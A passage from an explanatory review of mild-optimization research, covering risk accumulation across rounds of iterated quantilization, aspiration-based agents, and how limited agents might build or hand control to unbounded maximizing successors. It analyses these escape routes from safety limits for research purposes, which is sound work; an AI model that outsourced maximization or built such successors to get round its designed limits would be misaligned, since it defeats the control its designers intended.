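
Demski raises the serious objection to his own proposal that risk accumulates because the process runs many rounds. If a random draw from the safe distribution causes a catastrophe with probability c, the cost bound limits the risk of one round to c/q, but the limit on the total risk grows with each round until it guarantees nothing. With c = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, the risk can be as high as 0.1% for one round and nearly 10% for a hundred.

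He also sketches a reply. If each round produces better scoring rules and safer distributions, the next round can recognize catastrophes that the previous one could only hedge against. The risks might then shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small. How fast they shrink makes a large difference. Starting from 0.1% in the first round, the total risk would be about:

| How the risk changes | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
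|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Falls to 1/n of its original size in round n | 0.29% | 0.52% | 0.75% |
| Halves each round | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the middle row, the risk falls every round, but the total still grows without limit, though very slowly. If the risk halves each round, the total stays below 0.2% however many rounds there are. A commenter on the post suggests requiring each new system to halve the chance of catastrophe, as judged by the systems before it. This relies on their judgment, and the commenter concedes that a single bad estimate could lead to catastrophe. Demski says it isn't clear how to argue that the risk would fall by enough.

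His other main worry is that randomness does more damage here than in a single choice. If one round draws a poor scoring rule, it selects a worse system, which then supplies the distribution or the scoring rule for another round. The procedure won't necessarily correct this. There may also be many more systems with coherent but wrong values than systems with the right ones. In that case c is larger than the q needed to find a good system, so c/q exceeds 1 in the first round.

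The comment proposes starting from a system that already works and sampling only small modifications of it. Catastrophic changes then need to be rare only near a good system. But a small modification can still be dangerous through its effect on the system's successors. For example, it might leave the scoring rule nearly intact but make the system prefer successors with the opposite rule. Designers would have to compare the answers of a system's descendants as well as its own, and according to the comment, each further generation would probably make sampling significantly harder.

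### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators propose aspiration-based agents, which try to hit a target, such as an expected number of apples to bring home, rather than maximize a score. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) contrasts this with a satisficer, which could still maximize because it accepts any outcome that brings home enough apples.

At each step, the agent calculates the highest and lowest totals it could still expect after each available action. It picks one action that would leave it at or below the target and one that would leave it at or above, and chooses between them with probabilities that average out to the target. Suppose it wants 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market, where the smallest pack holds three. It goes to the market with probability 5/6, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. It then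 adjusts its target for the next step. The average provably comes out right if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct. The agent can therefore keep this guarantee while choosing step by step, with a manageable amount of computation each time, whereas a quantilizer has to rank whole policies to keep its bound.

A target for the average doesn't rule out M, because the agent can meet it with the kind of lottery that defeats the doubly bounded satisficer. The researchers show that an agent can meet any feasible target by tossing a suitably weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout, which they call catastrophic for safety. An agent told to restore the Earth's climate to its pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

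The algorithm in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* favors less extreme actions but leaves designers free to decide how the agent picks its candidates. The paper suggests using this freedom for safety. One criterion is how closely the agent follows a default policy, which it might learn by watching people. Suppose the agent picks in proportion to γ among the policies that meet its target. If γ(M) = 0.02 and 5% of policies meet the target, including all of M, the agent has a 40% chance of building a strong optimizer. A quantilizer has the same chance when the successful policies tie. If M scores slightly higher than the rest, the quantilizer's chance rises, but this agent's stays at 40%. With an easier target that half the policies meet, the chance is 4%. Aiming for a target thus removes the advantage M gets from scoring higher, but the chance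 of building a strong optimizer still grows as the target gets harder and fewer policies outside M meet it.

Another criterion, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. Keeping it low should steer the agent away from positions where it could do great damage, but building a maximizing successor might also keep it low. Suppose the agent has ten yes-or-no choices left, and each combination leads to a different future. It could produce any of 2¹⁰ futures, so its disordering potential is 10 bits. If it hands control to a maximizer whose behavior the agent's model can predict exactly, only one future remains and the potential falls to zero.

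The paper also finds that an agent may become milder over time. If it starts with a satisficer's goal of getting at least a certain total, the algorithm shifts and shrinks the acceptable range after each step. The top of the range can then fall below the most the agent could achieve, so maximizing is no longer acceptable. Armstrong predicted the opposite change for satisficers. However, the agent becomes milder because the algorithm sets new targets, and an agent that could replace the algorithm would not be bound by them.

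The paper doesn't analyze agents that build other agents or modify themselves, and it uses "successor" only for the next state of the world. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) notes in a footnote that the project's rule against maximizing might be hard to apply if an agent could "outsource" maximization or otherwise cause others to do it. The footnote says that a rule against causing other agents to maximize would be needed, but that this is beyond the project's scope for now. The same post says designers must hard-code the decision algorithm so that it can't emerge from training. This keeps an unplanned maximizer from arising in the agent's own decision-making, but it doesn't stop the agent from writing another program that maximizes.

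### The lack of experiments

None of these works reports a test of whether limited agents build less limited ones. Carey's quantilizers could not build successors, and the numerical experiments in the aspiration paper measure how many attempts the algorithm needs to find its reference policies. Yudkowsky's explanation in *Mild optimization* is that delegation to a stronger agent and the deliberate creation of daemons were both hard to exhibit in the machine learning of the time and hard to represent faithfully in a toy problem. He therefore expected progress to come mainly from mathematical analysis of agents with unlimited computing power.

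Researchers could run a basic test of selection with only a model that writes programs. They could have it write 10,000 entries for a forecasting contest, run them in isolation, and count how many train or search for a strong optimizer. If 200 entries did, including 60 of the 100 best-scoring ones, then γ(M) would be 2% and a 0.01-quantilizer would build a strong optimizer 60% of the time. They could repeat the count after adding a filter or an influence penalty. But they would first have to agree on which programs belonged in M.
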